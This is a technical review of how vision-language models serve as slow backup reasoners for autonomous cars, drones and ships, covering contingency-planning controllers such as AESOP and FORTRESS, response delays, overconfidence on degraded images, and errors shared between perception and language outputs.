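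The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't explain why the assistant gave that answer. The case still matters for choosing an override rule, because the primary stack had correctly stopped the car and the backup's answer undid that. If the backup could only add caution, or if clearing a hazard required a second confirmation, the "No" alone would not have let the car proceed. Every company told Markey that its vehicles reject unsafe advice, and his office cites this case as a reason to doubt that. A car can reject a path that leads into an obstacle, but it has little basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not settle itself.

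The NTSB account shows that one answer was wrong, but it doesn't show that remote assistants caused the wider problem of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025 to fix software that could let them do this. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether that fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars.

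### Cloud and onboard models in a surge

Like the human pool, a VLM in the cloud would have limited capacity and be useless without a connection. The capacity limit is much easier to fix. The Leeds edge server answered a request every 1.6 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 37 a minute, so five such cards would cover all 167 requests in the example even if each handled one at a time. Training and employing enough assistants for a rare peak costs far more. But the operator still has to have the servers ready before the surge, and with edge servers, the few machines nearby would have to handle the whole surge from one district.

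Adding servers doesn't help a car that has lost its connection. Smith notes that if the blackout had also taken down the wireless networks, no car could have received help. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a place to pull over. In a crowded city during a blackout, hundreds of cars may be looking for one at the same time.

An onboard model runs on each car's own processor, so it avoids both the network and the shared queue. It still has to encode the input and generate an answer, which on a vehicle's computer can take longer than a cloud model's entire response. Many cars can also still fail in the same way, since identical models can make the same mistake at every dark traffic signal.

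The queue can still return if the onboard model passes doubtful cases to people. In the example, if the model settled 80 percent of the 167 requests a minute, 33 a minute would go to the pool, well within its capacity. If it settled only 20 percent, 134 a minute would remain, and the backlog would grow again.

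## Controlling the vehicle while it waits

After a vehicle calls the backup model, its controller has to keep driving or flying it until the answer arrives. Some robots can stop instead. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that detects an anomaly and pauses the robot, bringing it to a controlled stop or releasing the robot's grip if necessary. The system then consults a large model, allowing ten seconds for each request and a minute for the whole recovery.

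A car in fast traffic can't pause like this. If it carries on as before, a manoeuvre that was safe at the time of the call may be unsafe when the answer arrives, as *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) points out. The car also loses options as it moves, since it may pass the last exit or get too close to an obstacle to stop. A good controller can prevent this by choosing movements that keep several responses possible.

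### Keeping several responses possible

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second detects a strange object 100 metres ahead, and the backup needs five seconds to work out whether the car can safely drive over it. Braking firmly at 6 m/s², the car needs 33 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed, it will be too close to stop after 3.3 seconds, which is before the answer arrives. If it starts slowing gently at 1.3 m/s², after five seconds it is 16 metres from the object and needs 15 metres to stop by braking firmly, so it can still either stop or carry on.

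Control engineers call this *contingency planning*. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes reactive methods, which switch to a fallback once the system has confirmed a problem, from proactive ones, which plan for several outcomes while the true one is still unknown. A proactive plan is shaped like a tree. The trunk is the movement that suits every outcome, and each branch continues it for one outcome. At a junction where an oncoming car might turn across the road, the vehicle drives on in one branch and stops in the other.

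Many of these planners use *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the new position. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) builds a trunk by requiring the control commands to be identical in every branch until a set branching time, so the car doesn't need to identify which branch it is on before then.

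A planner can give the branches equal or unequal weight. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) simulated a car approaching a traffic light whose colour it could not yet detect. One controller optimised its driving for a green light and only ensured that the car could still stop, while another weighted both outcomes by their probability. They performed about equally well when red was unlikely, but the second did better when red was likely.

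When a vehicle is waiting for a backup model, the unknown outcome is the model's answer, and the branching time is the latest time the answer should arrive. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system built on this idea, mainly for drones.

### How AESOP detects an anomaly

AESOP's trigger is an embedding-distance monitor, but in its main version it compares descriptions in words instead of images. It works as follows:

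1. Before deployment, an object detector turns recordings of normal operation into lists of objects and their positions, such as a football on the ground. A language model converts each list, together with a description of the robot's task, into an embedding eᵢ. The system stores these embeddings in a cache.
2. During operation, the system converts the current camera image into an embedding e in the same way.
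3. It finds the stored embedding most similar to e and computes the anomaly score s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖). A score of −1 means that the cache contains an exact match, and higher scores mean less familiar scenes.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system raises an alarm and calls the slow model.

Engineers set τ by scoring each stored embedding against all the others and taking a quantile of the scores. They have to leave each embedding out of its own comparison because it would match itself perfectly. If they use the 95 percent quantile, 95 percent of normal scenes score at or below τ.

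The slow model is a large language model (LLM) that receives a text description of the scene and a list of possible responses. It outputs 0 if the anomaly is harmless and the robot can continue, or the number of a *recovery region*, such as an alternative landing site.

The small embedding models detected anomalies better than GPT-4, a much larger model. MPNet, which has 110 million parameters, correctly classified 93 percent of written air taxi scenes as normal or anomalous. GPT-4 correctly classified 75 percent when it answered immediately and 86 percent when it reasoned first. The comparison somewhat favours the embedding models because they had a cache covering nearly every normal object in the test, and GPT-4 did not.

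The anomaly detector did worse when it relied on real perception or was used in unfamiliar places. On simulated street scenes, a larger embedding model, Mistral, caught 95 percent of anomalies with 5 percent false alarms, but only when Sinha and colleagues supplied a correct list of the objects in view. With the object detector's list, Mistral's accuracy was at best 70 percent. The object detector often labelled real stop signs in the simulator as pictures of stop signs, which made them hard to tell from the anomaly in the test, a stop sign printed on a billboard. When the cache left out the routes on which anomalies occurred, Mistral's false alarms rose to 19 percent. For CLIP, which embeds the image directly, they rose from 5 to 57 percent, because a new street looks different even if nothing on it is dangerous.

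### How AESOP keeps its options open

AESOP's controller plans one *nominal trajectory* towards the robot's goal and one *recovery trajectory* to each available recovery region. Let T be the number of time steps in a plan, and K the largest number of steps that the LLM should need to answer. At each step the controller minimises the cost of the nominal trajectory, subject to these constraints:

| Requirement | In symbols |
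|---|---|
| Every plan follows the robot's dynamics | xⁱ(k+1) = f(xⁱ(k), uⁱ(k)) |
| Every plan respects limits on position, speed and control commands | xⁱ(k) ∈ X, uⁱ(k) ∈ U |
| Each recovery trajectory ends in its own region | xⁱ(T+1) ∈ Rᵢ |
| All plans start with the same command | uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0) |
| All recovery trajectories have the same commands for the first K steps | uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) |

Here x is the robot's state, including its position and speed, u is the command, and plan 0 is the nominal plan. The fourth constraint ensures that each step towards the goal is also a valid first step towards recovery. The last constraint forms the trunk, which lets the robot wait K steps before it has to choose between recovery regions.

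The controller's objective includes only the cost of the nominal trajectory, so it resembles the controller that optimised for a green light. This suits a drone whose alarms are mostly harmless. If most alarms were serious, the drone would probably do better to head towards the recovery regions sooner.

In one of the flights by Sinha and colleagues, a drone approaches a red box to land on it, but another drone is already there. Its two recovery options are to land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. The cache contains drones on the ground but none on a landing box, so the anomaly score exceeds the threshold. The system sends a description of the scene to GPT-3.5 Turbo and allows it 4.3 seconds to respond, or 86 steps of 0.05 seconds. Each plan covers 10 seconds, or 200 steps.

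The drone backs away from the red box to where it can still reach both the blue box and the holding zone. As it waits, the controller shortens the trunk and the plans. After two seconds it has used 40 steps, so the recovery trajectories have to agree for only 46 more steps and reach their regions within 160 steps. When the LLM chooses the blue box, the controller drops the other option and the drone lands on the blue box. With an earlier answer, the drone would have committed sooner. If the LLM had judged the anomaly harmless, the drone would have sped up again and landed on the red box.

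### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the controller can find a valid set of plans at the start, the robot always stays within its limits on position, speed and commands, and can always reach at least one recovery region. They also prove that, under the same condition, if the LLM chooses a region after an alarm, the robot reaches it within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

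The proof is by induction. If the robot has a valid plan now, after one step the rest of that plan is still valid but one step too short. The controller can add the missing step because each recovery region is *control invariant*, meaning that from any point inside it, some permitted command keeps the robot inside. A landed drone and a car parked on the shoulder both meet this condition.

The argument also explains why the theorem guarantees only one reachable region before an alarm. Each step uses up one step of the trunk, so the old plans share only K − 1 more steps, and the controller may not find a new K-step trunk that leads to several regions. A plan for a single region doesn't need a shared trunk, so it remains valid, but the LLM then has no alternative if that region turns out to be unsafe. In the experiments, several simple options stayed reachable throughout.

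The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The detector has to raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the robot carries on with its original task.
- The LLM has to answer within K steps.
- The model of the dynamics has to be correct, since the proof allows for no wind or tracking error.
- The limits and the recovery regions have to stay the same. The proof doesn't cover a landing site that somebody drives onto during the wait.

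Even when all of these hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the LLM chooses correctly. In a variant of the flight, other drones occupied both boxes. The controller still kept a route to the blue box open, because its constraints included the box's location but not whether it was occupied. The LLM correctly chose the holding zone, but if it had chosen the blue box, the drone would have flown there, as the theorem guarantees, and hit the other drone.

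This division is typical of the wider field. Zheng and colleagues found that planners usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, but engineers still rely heavily on tests for anomalies that depend on the meaning of a scene.

### AESOP's results and the missing seconds

In 500 simulated flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time one to four seconds after the start, and the LLM chose a landing area. AESOP reached the chosen area every time. An earlier controller from the same group, which kept recovery plans ready but did not account for the LLM's delay, succeeded in 23 percent of flights. A controller that began planning a recovery only after the LLM answered succeeded in 15 percent.

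AESOP's perfect score is close to what the theorem implies, since the LLM's delay in the simulation stayed within the theorem's limit. The failures of the other two controllers are more informative. With the earlier controller, the drone always had somewhere to land, but the areas it could reach changed while the LLM was reasoning, so it often could no longer reach the field the LLM chose. Preparing fallbacks isn't enough unless the controller also keeps them reachable until the LLM answers.

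The simulation allowed the LLM 1.5 seconds, a figure that Sinha and colleagues took from earlier work with GPT-4. Their own measurements on the drone's computer, a Jetson AGX Orin, were very different:

| Component | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning all trajectories | 0.023 s | 0.019 s |
| Object detector (OWL-ViT) | 0.025 s | 0.002 s |
| Small embedding model (MPNet) | 0.028 s | 0.005 s |
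| Larger embedding model (Mistral) | 0.32 s | 0.08 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning, in the cloud | 3.10 s | 0.85 s |
| GPT-4 with reasoning, in the cloud | 18.88 s | 3.92 s |

The fast parts easily ran ten times a second. But GPT-4 with reasoning took more than twelve times as long as the simulation allowed, and more than four times the length of the simulation's four-second plans. It also judged anomalies best. On the air-taxi scenes, it called for a fallback in 89 percent of hazardous anomalies and 10 percent of harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning, which was fast enough for the real drone, called for one in 82 percent of hazardous anomalies and 28 percent of harmless ones.

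The 100 percent recovery rate and the 89 percent detection rate therefore don't describe one working system. A drone using GPT-4 would have needed to keep its recovery options available for roughly 25 seconds to allow for most of the slower replies. The sidewalk tests showed that some newer models are much faster, but didn't measure how well those models assess anomalies.

All the scenarios demonstrated on a real drone ended as intended. The drone landed normally when the red box was free, diverted to the blue box or the holding zone when necessary, and carried on after the LLM correctly dismissed an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground. The flights show that the parts work together on real hardware, but Sinha and colleagues don't give a success rate over repeated flights. The drone flew below one metre per second and a motion-capture system in the room supplied its position, yet it still made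 a small jump before landing on the blue box. The controller's model left out the extra lift a drone gets close to a surface, and motion capture failed just above the box. The theorem assumes correct dynamics, so it doesn't cover either error.

The limit of 4.3 seconds came from 500 test calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 95 percent of which finished within that time. About one call in twenty would therefore be late, although none was late during the flights. AESOP has no rule for a late reply, whereas the sidewalk robot tested by Peng and colleagues follows its planner when a reply is late. Sinha and colleagues leave an automatic choice of fallback to future work.

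Another approach is to use a model that can stop reasoning at any time. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a driving model that can always produce a valid trajectory in a single pass through the network. If there is time, it reasons first to improve the trajectory. It plans ten times a second, so the car never has to wait for an answer. This is closer to the always-on design than to a backup.

### FORTRESS: reasoning before the emergency

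AESOP needs its recovery regions defined in advance, and its LLM starts reasoning only after the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, which does the slow reasoning earlier, while the robot is operating normally or even before it sets off.

The first is a list of places to go. An engineer writes a general strategy, such as landing on an empty flat roof. Molmo, a VLM, then marks suitable points in the camera image, and the system stores their coordinates. This takes 5.8 seconds, which is harmless during an ordinary flight.

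The second is a list of hazards. A large model receives a description of the surroundings and names general types of danger, such as high temperature, a person nearby or a chemical spill. FORTRESS converts each name φ into an embedding e_φ. It also embeds many descriptions of situations known to be safe and measures how far each is from the hazard, using

d = 1 − (e · e_φ) / (‖e‖ ‖e_φ‖).

It then sets a cutoff distance Δ_φ so that at most a chosen share of the safe descriptions are closer to the hazard than Δ_φ.

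When a separate monitor raises an alarm, an object detector describes what is near each possible position x. The position counts as dangerous if

θ_φ(x) = Δ_φ − d > 0.

In a test with a four-legged robot on a building site, FORTRESS treated a person or a ladder alone as safe but flagged a person standing on a ladder as a risk of worker injury. Its safe examples included no such scene.

A planner then searches for a path to one of the stored places, rating each path by its most dangerous point. If every path to that place crosses a dangerous area, the planner tries the next place. Checking for hazards took 0.011 seconds on the drone's computer and planning took 1.28 seconds, so there is still a delay after an alarm. A car at 50 km/h would travel 18 metres in that time.

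Ganai and colleagues compared the prepared hazard list with asking a large model directly whether each scene was safe. The boat and road-vehicle scenes were synthetic text, and those for the walking robot came from a real one. The scores are balanced accuracy:

| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
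| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The best version of FORTRESS beat every directly prompted model in all three settings, but it used a different embedding model in each. A developer who had to pick one before seeing the results would gain much less. Voyage AI, the best of the three on average, averaged 0.86 across the settings, against 0.84 for o3-mini. For the walking robot, the best version of FORTRESS caught 82 percent of hazards, compared with 100 percent for o4-mini, but scored higher overall because it raised far fewer false alarms. Its clearest advantage is speed, since o3-mini and o4-mini took about three seconds per scene.

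In simulation, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a rooftop in more than 90 percent of cases. In the cases where it failed, every roof had something unsafe on it. Ganai and colleagues also tested an adapted version of AESOP, which avoided physical obstacles but not other dangers. It planned paths close to a fire engine and to people at a rooftop party. Another method kept four metres away from every object and often found no path.

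This comparison supports checking the route for hazards, but it doesn't show that FORTRESS handles delay better than AESOP, because the adapted version used FORTRESS's planner instead of AESOP's controller and every test began after the alarm. On real hardware, a drone passed over model buildings that had a fire, a construction area and parked vehicles on their roofs, and landed on a roof garden.

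Advance preparation has two weaknesses. A stored place can become unsafe, so FORTRESS has to check it again after the alarm. If people have since walked onto a stored roof and the object detector misses them, FORTRESS will still treat the roof as empty. The hazard list can also be incomplete. Longer lists, of up to 50 hazards, generally improved detection on synthetic drone scenes, but an object that resembles none of the listed hazards will be treated as safe. AESOP's LLM at least receives a description of the scene that caused the alarm.

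### Choosing a manoeuvre at sea

On the vessel built by Christensen and colleagues, which has no stored destinations, the VLM picks one of the numbered paths described earlier. The vessel holds position if it doesn't receive a valid reply in time. Sinha and Ganai were also part of this team, so the evidence for all three systems comes partly from the same people.

The manoeuvre only has to keep the vessel safe until a remote operator takes over, as a draft international code for autonomous ships would require. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels in which a takeover could take more than 20 seconds, and surveys suggesting that it can take minutes on merchant ships.

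The VLM's choices were tested on 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. An image model added the fires and signs to real photographs. At least eleven people judged each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60 percent of them approved of it. The majority choice from three GPT-5 answers, at a low reasoning setting, was acceptable in 68 percent of scenes. Always turning to starboard was acceptable in 50 percent, and always holding position in 45 percent.

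The gap is uncertain because there are so few scenes. The 95 percent interval is 52 to 80 percent for GPT-5 and 35 to 65 percent for turning to starboard. The vessel holds position when the VLM fails, but in more than half of the scenes the judges did not agree that this default was acceptable.

The VLMs were better at describing a danger than at choosing a path away from it. The best model scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 for describing the hazard, its implications and a sensible response. Matching that response to one of 16 numbered choices is harder, and sometimes no good path was on the list. In ten simulated fire scenes, GPT-5's choices left the vessel on average 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. But after the first ten seconds, GPT-5's choices had brought the vessel 0.3 metres closer, because every path led forwards.

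The whole sequence, from the alert to the operator steering the vessel to a dock, worked in five trials on the water. Christensen and colleagues raised the alert by hand, and the slower version of GPT-5 they used took about 30 seconds to answer. An operator who needed only 20 seconds would have taken over before the answer arrived. The researchers recommend models that answer in under ten seconds, and suggest querying the model again as the scene changes.

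In a separate test on ship images, AESOP's detector caught all ten artificial anomalies and raised false alarms on about 4 percent of 100 ordinary images. But a cloud VLM had to describe each image first, which limited the detector to one image every second or two. A trigger like this calls a large model for every image it checks, so it loses much of the saving that a triggered design is meant to provide.

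### What each system needs beforehand

The three systems do different parts of the work in advance:

| | AESOP | FORTRESS | Maritime system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places to go | Engineers define recovery regions | A VLM finds them during normal operation | None, since software draws paths after the alert |
| Knowledge of danger | Examples of normal scenes | Examples of safe scenes and a list of hazards | None for the choice of path, and normal images for the alert |
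| Motion and timing | A model of the dynamics and a limit on the LLM's delay | A model of the dynamics and a limit on tracking error | A calibrated camera, software that recognises water, and a time limit |
| Large model's task after the alarm | Judge the anomaly and choose a region | None | Choose a numbered path |
| If that step fails | Not specified | Try the next stored place | Hold position and notify the operator |

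The maritime system needs the least location-specific preparation, but it depends on the vessel being able to wait. The tests assumed that the vessel started from rest, and its normal speed is only two knots. A car on a motorway cannot hold its position, so it needs somewhere to go and a controller that ensures it can still get there.

Emergency lanes and exits would be natural recovery regions for such a car, and a map could supply many of them. Where the map has none, a VLM could look for stopping places during normal driving, as in FORTRESS, and AESOP's controller could keep them reachable during a model call. None of the three studies tests this combination. The combined system would also have to handle traffic, because a gap in the next lane is neither fixed nor control invariant. Ganai and colleagues list merging into moving traffic among the fallbacks that FORTRESS can't yet handle.

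## How reliable the backup model is on the inputs it receives

A controller can keep a vehicle safe until the backup model answers, but the answer also has to be right. Published accuracy figures for VLMs are a poor guide to how often it will be, because they average over all kinds of images, while a backup receives only the inputs that made the primary stack unsure. Many of these are dark or blurred, or show objects that are partly hidden or unusual.

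### Why average accuracy can mislead

The trigger picks inputs because they are difficult, so the backup's accuracy on them can be far from its average. This is a *selection effect*. Suppose a VLM correctly labels 95 percent of all the objects in a driving dataset, and the trigger sends it 5 percent of them. The VLM could be right on 97.4 percent of the objects it never receives and on only half of those it does, and still average 95 percent. A designer therefore needs to know the backup's accuracy on the inputs that the trigger sends. That accuracy should be lowest where the image itself is poor, as with the object in thick fog, and higher where a clear image shows something the detector has no class for.

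Few studies directly measure the backup model's accuracy on the inputs it receives, but Bailo's offline Doom test allows an estimate. Sending the fast model's least confident 30 percent of decisions to the reasoning model raised overall accuracy by 19 points. Accuracy on those decisions therefore rose by about 63 points, so the reasoning model must have been right on at least about 63 percent of them. It was right on 69 percent of all decisions, so its accuracy on the selected ones was at most about 6 points lower. However, both models read the same clear text description, so the test did not cover degraded input such as fog.

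GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than UniAD on object attributes, but Yang and colleagues measured this over every object, not just the doubtful ones.

*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) comes closer by testing a VLM on cases chosen to be hard. A detector proposes boxes that might match a written description, and the system must reject them all if nothing in the image matches. When the image contained no object of the right category, a threshold on the detector's score wrongly accepted a box in 44 percent of cases, while a VLM answering yes or no did so in 1 percent. On harder mismatches, the rates were 81 percent for the detector and 9 percent for the VLM. Some of these harder images contained a match, so the VLM's true error rate was probably below 9 percent. But the VLM rejected more genuine matches than a verifier trained for the task, and the verifier was more accurate overall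 on the hard cases (86 percent against 80).

These results are encouraging for using a VLM to check detections, but less so for calling it only when the detector's confidence is low. The detector's errors were boxes that scored above the threshold, so a low-confidence trigger would not have sent them to the VLM.

A backup would probably do better if the primary stack marked the doubtful object than if the backup had to search the whole scene. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) reports that detectors find objects well in crowded scenes but struggle with rare categories, while VLMs recognise rare objects well but often miss some objects in a crowd. Its labelling method therefore uses detectors to propose boxes and a VLM to check each one.

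### Answers that don't depend on the image

A VLM can also give a plausible answer without using the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), tested for this with DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about driving. They gave 12 VLMs clean images and images with 15 kinds of corruption, including darkness, snow, motion blur and a failed camera. They also replaced the images with black ones, so that only the text of the question carried information.

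One group of questions asked whether a vehicle was going ahead, turning left or turning right. The accuracies were:

| | With a clean image | With no image |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3% | – |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |

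GPT-4o did no better with the image than without it. The question gave the object's position in the camera view, and a vehicle in the middle of the front camera's view is usually going ahead, so a model could guess the answer without the image. LLaVA-1.5 always answered "going ahead" and scored 50 percent, so GPT-4o's 59 percent was only 9 points better than always giving that answer. A large drop in score without the image is a good sign in this test because it means the model either used the image or declined to answer without it.

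When Xie and colleagues corrupted the images, human accuracy fell sharply, while most VLMs' accuracy hardly changed. The VLMs could be robust to corruption, but a model that ignores the image would also score the same on clean and corrupted images. A developer can check whether a model is using the image by asking the same questions without it.

The models did detect some of the corruption. When the question mentioned snow, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 points and LLaVA-NeXT's by 32, partly because the models now sometimes replied that they couldn't answer from the image. For a backup, such a reply is better than a confident guess. A system that detects a dirty camera or a dark road could mention it in the question, although this may also make the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

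Xie and colleagues also used a VLM to identify the type of corruption in an image, so that the system could choose a program to clean up the image before a detector processed it. This raised the score of one detector, BEVFormer, on corrupted images from 30.6 to 35.4 out of 100. BEVFormer scored 51.7 on clean images, so the method recovered just under a quarter of the loss caused by corruption.

### Confidence on degraded images

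Newer models than those in DriveBench also give unreliable confidence scores. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen and colleagues tested five models of up to ten billion parameters on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. Glare did the most damage on questions from nuScenes, which ask about the presence, number and state of objects:

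| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The AUROC comes from an uncertainty score that accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned on driving questions, became slightly more accurate in glare while its confidence became less informative, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the change.

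Qwen3.5's expected calibration error rose from 0.50 on clean images to 0.63 in glare, while its accuracy fell by 13 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was its accuracy plus this error. Its confidence then stayed almost the same, at about 92 percent on clean images and 93 percent in glare.

On questions from the French driving theory test, corrupting the images changed accuracy by little more than 2 points. But the AUROC of the confidence scores was only 0.49 to 0.57, even on clean images. An override rule that relies on the VLM's confidence, like the one Yang and colleagues used, would get almost no useful information from such scores.

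Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that strengthens the parts of the image most relevant to the question. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory test by about 7 points but lowered it on questions about distance and direction.

The point at which accuracy fails is clearer in an experiment by Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, which measured fog in metres of visibility. They computed the brightness of each point in the image as

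I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−3.912 × z / V),

where J is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, z is its distance from the camera and V is the visibility. An object 14 metres away keeps about 40 percent of its contrast when visibility is 60 metres, but only 2 percent when visibility is 14 metres.

Five VLMs with two to five billion parameters had to identify an object in a red box from four options. Their accuracy fell halfway to chance when visibility dropped to 12 to 16 metres. The typical distance in the scenes was about 14 metres, so the models kept working until the objects had nearly disappeared. Their overconfidence was a more serious problem. At a visibility of 2 metres, four of the five were no better than chance, but their average confidence was still between 0.68 and 0.84.

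An explicit option to decline worked much better. When the list of answers included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. With a plain "I don't know", one model began declining too late. Fauzan and Surya also found that the five fog levels in ImageNet-C, a common robustness test, correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, well outside the range in which the models failed. A model can therefore pass that test and still give confident guesses in dense fog. The study used artificial fog and small models, and larger models may behave differently.

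Some failures occur even on clean images. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, darkened, blurred and partly covered images from Cityscapes. The average overlap between the true regions and those marked by a specialised network, DeepLabV3+, fell from 77 percent on the clean images to 26 percent on the darkest. Qwen2-VL left out at least one safety-critical object, such as a pedestrian or traffic sign, in 72 percent of the clean images and 70 percent of the darkest.

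Cheng and Li conclude that moderate damage to perception causes severe failures in VLMs, but these omission rates don't support that conclusion for Qwen2-VL. Their measure of safety judgement is also weak, because it counts unclear replies as errors. On every clean image, they scored Qwen2-VL as wrong about whether it was safe to proceed, but only 4 percent of its replies contained a decision that software could read. The VLMs received the degraded images, not the specialised network's output, so the study doesn't show how a VLM responds to mistakes in that output.

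### Whether both models fail on the same inputs

In the earlier example, the trigger sent 100 objects to the backup, which corrected 24 of the primary stack's 30 errors and changed 14 correct labels to wrong ones. If the two models instead tended to fail on the same objects, the backup might correct only 12 errors and introduce 2. It would still be right on 80 of the 100 objects, and always accepting its answer would still leave 10 fewer errors. But a perfect override rule could remove only 12 errors instead of 24, because the backup would also be wrong on the other 18 objects that the primary stack got wrong.

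Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) report figures in *Commit2Drive* that can be used to estimate this overlap. They tested ORION, a driving model with one set of outputs for detected objects and traffic lights and another for answering questions in words. In simulated driving, they compared both with the simulator's true state. They counted as a hazard any vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that would meet the front of the car within three seconds at constant speed.

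| Question | Perception output right | Language output right | Outputs disagreed | Language output wrong when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | 95.5% | 87.0% | 12.9% | 84% |
| Is there a red light for the car's lane? | 95.7% | 95.5% | 7.1% | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues left out borderline cases, so the hazard disagreements cover 8,950 frames. Disagreement was more common in complex scenes (14.8 percent) than in simple ones (3.7 percent), and a backup would probably receive more complex scenes.

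When two yes-or-no answers disagree, exactly one is wrong. The perception and language outputs disagreed about hazards in 12.9 percent of frames, and the language output was the wrong one in 84 percent of those, or 10.8 percent of all frames. It was wrong in 13.0 percent of frames overall, so both outputs were wrong in the remaining 2.2 percent. The perception output was wrong in 4.5 percent of frames, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.6 percent. Shared errors were thus almost four times as common as chance would predict, assuming the accuracy figures cover the same frames. The language output was also wrong in about half of the frames where the perception output was wrong about a hazard. The figures for red lights also imply about four times as many shared errors as chance would predict.

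If ORION's language output always replaced its perception output, hazard errors would nearly triple, from 4.5 to 13.0 percent of frames. For red lights, the same rule would make almost no difference. An override rule may therefore need to depend on the question. Predicting a collision depends on position and speed, which the perception output measures directly. A VLM is more likely to help identify an object or interpret a gesture.

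The 84 percent figure doesn't predict how a separate backup would perform. It covers disagreements in all scored frames, not just the frames where perception had low confidence and was probably less accurate. ORION is also a single, jointly trained model whose two outputs depend on the same image encoder, so if the encoder fails to capture a distant cyclist, both outputs can miss the cyclist. A separate VLM has its own encoder and training data, so some of its errors should differ from the perception system's.

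Joint training may also have made ORION's language output weaker than a separate VLM's would be. Zhang and colleagues argue that later training of such models mainly rewards the planned trajectory and neglects the language output. On recorded drives, ORION's stated decision to yield or not matched the expert driver's in 49 percent of frames, while its planned trajectory matched in 80 percent.

Separate training doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes images on which three independently trained VLMs ignored the visual evidence and gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, such as denying that an object was present. The examples come from cases in which several models failed, so they don't show how often this happens. Asking a second VLM to check the first will not catch these shared errors, which weaken any safety argument that assumes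 the models make independent errors.

A designer can also make the backup's answer depend on the primary stack's through the prompt. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests VLMs on pictures of objects with an essential part missing, and finds that they often report the part as visible. In one version of the test, the model is asked again and given a simulated detector report that the part was "NOT DETECTED", with a confidence of 0.03. Such a report may correct a careless answer, but if the backup only repeats the report, its agreement adds no evidence. It is safer to ask the backup about the image first and show it the primary stack's answer only afterwards.

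### Where a VLM withstands errors better

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of VLMs comes from deliberate attacks on specialised networks. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, fine-tuned six VLMs and three specialised networks on the same data for each task. They then tested all of them on attacks that were not in the training data. One attack cast shadows on traffic signs, another put a dirty-looking patch on the road to mislead lane centring, and the third camouflaged vehicles. The last column averages the losses of the six VLMs:

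| Task | Specialised network, normal images | Specialised network, under attack | Loss | Average loss of the VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic signs | 94.9% | 55.8% | 39 points | 13 points |
| Choosing the steering direction | 90.9% | 50.5% | 40 points | 8 points |
| Detecting vehicles | 97.0% | 62.3% | 35 points | 5 points |

The best VLM, NVILA-8B, lost less than half a point on steering and vehicle detection. It lost 13 points on signs but was still right 86 percent of the time. These large differences support the idea that a VLM can be right when a specialised network is not.

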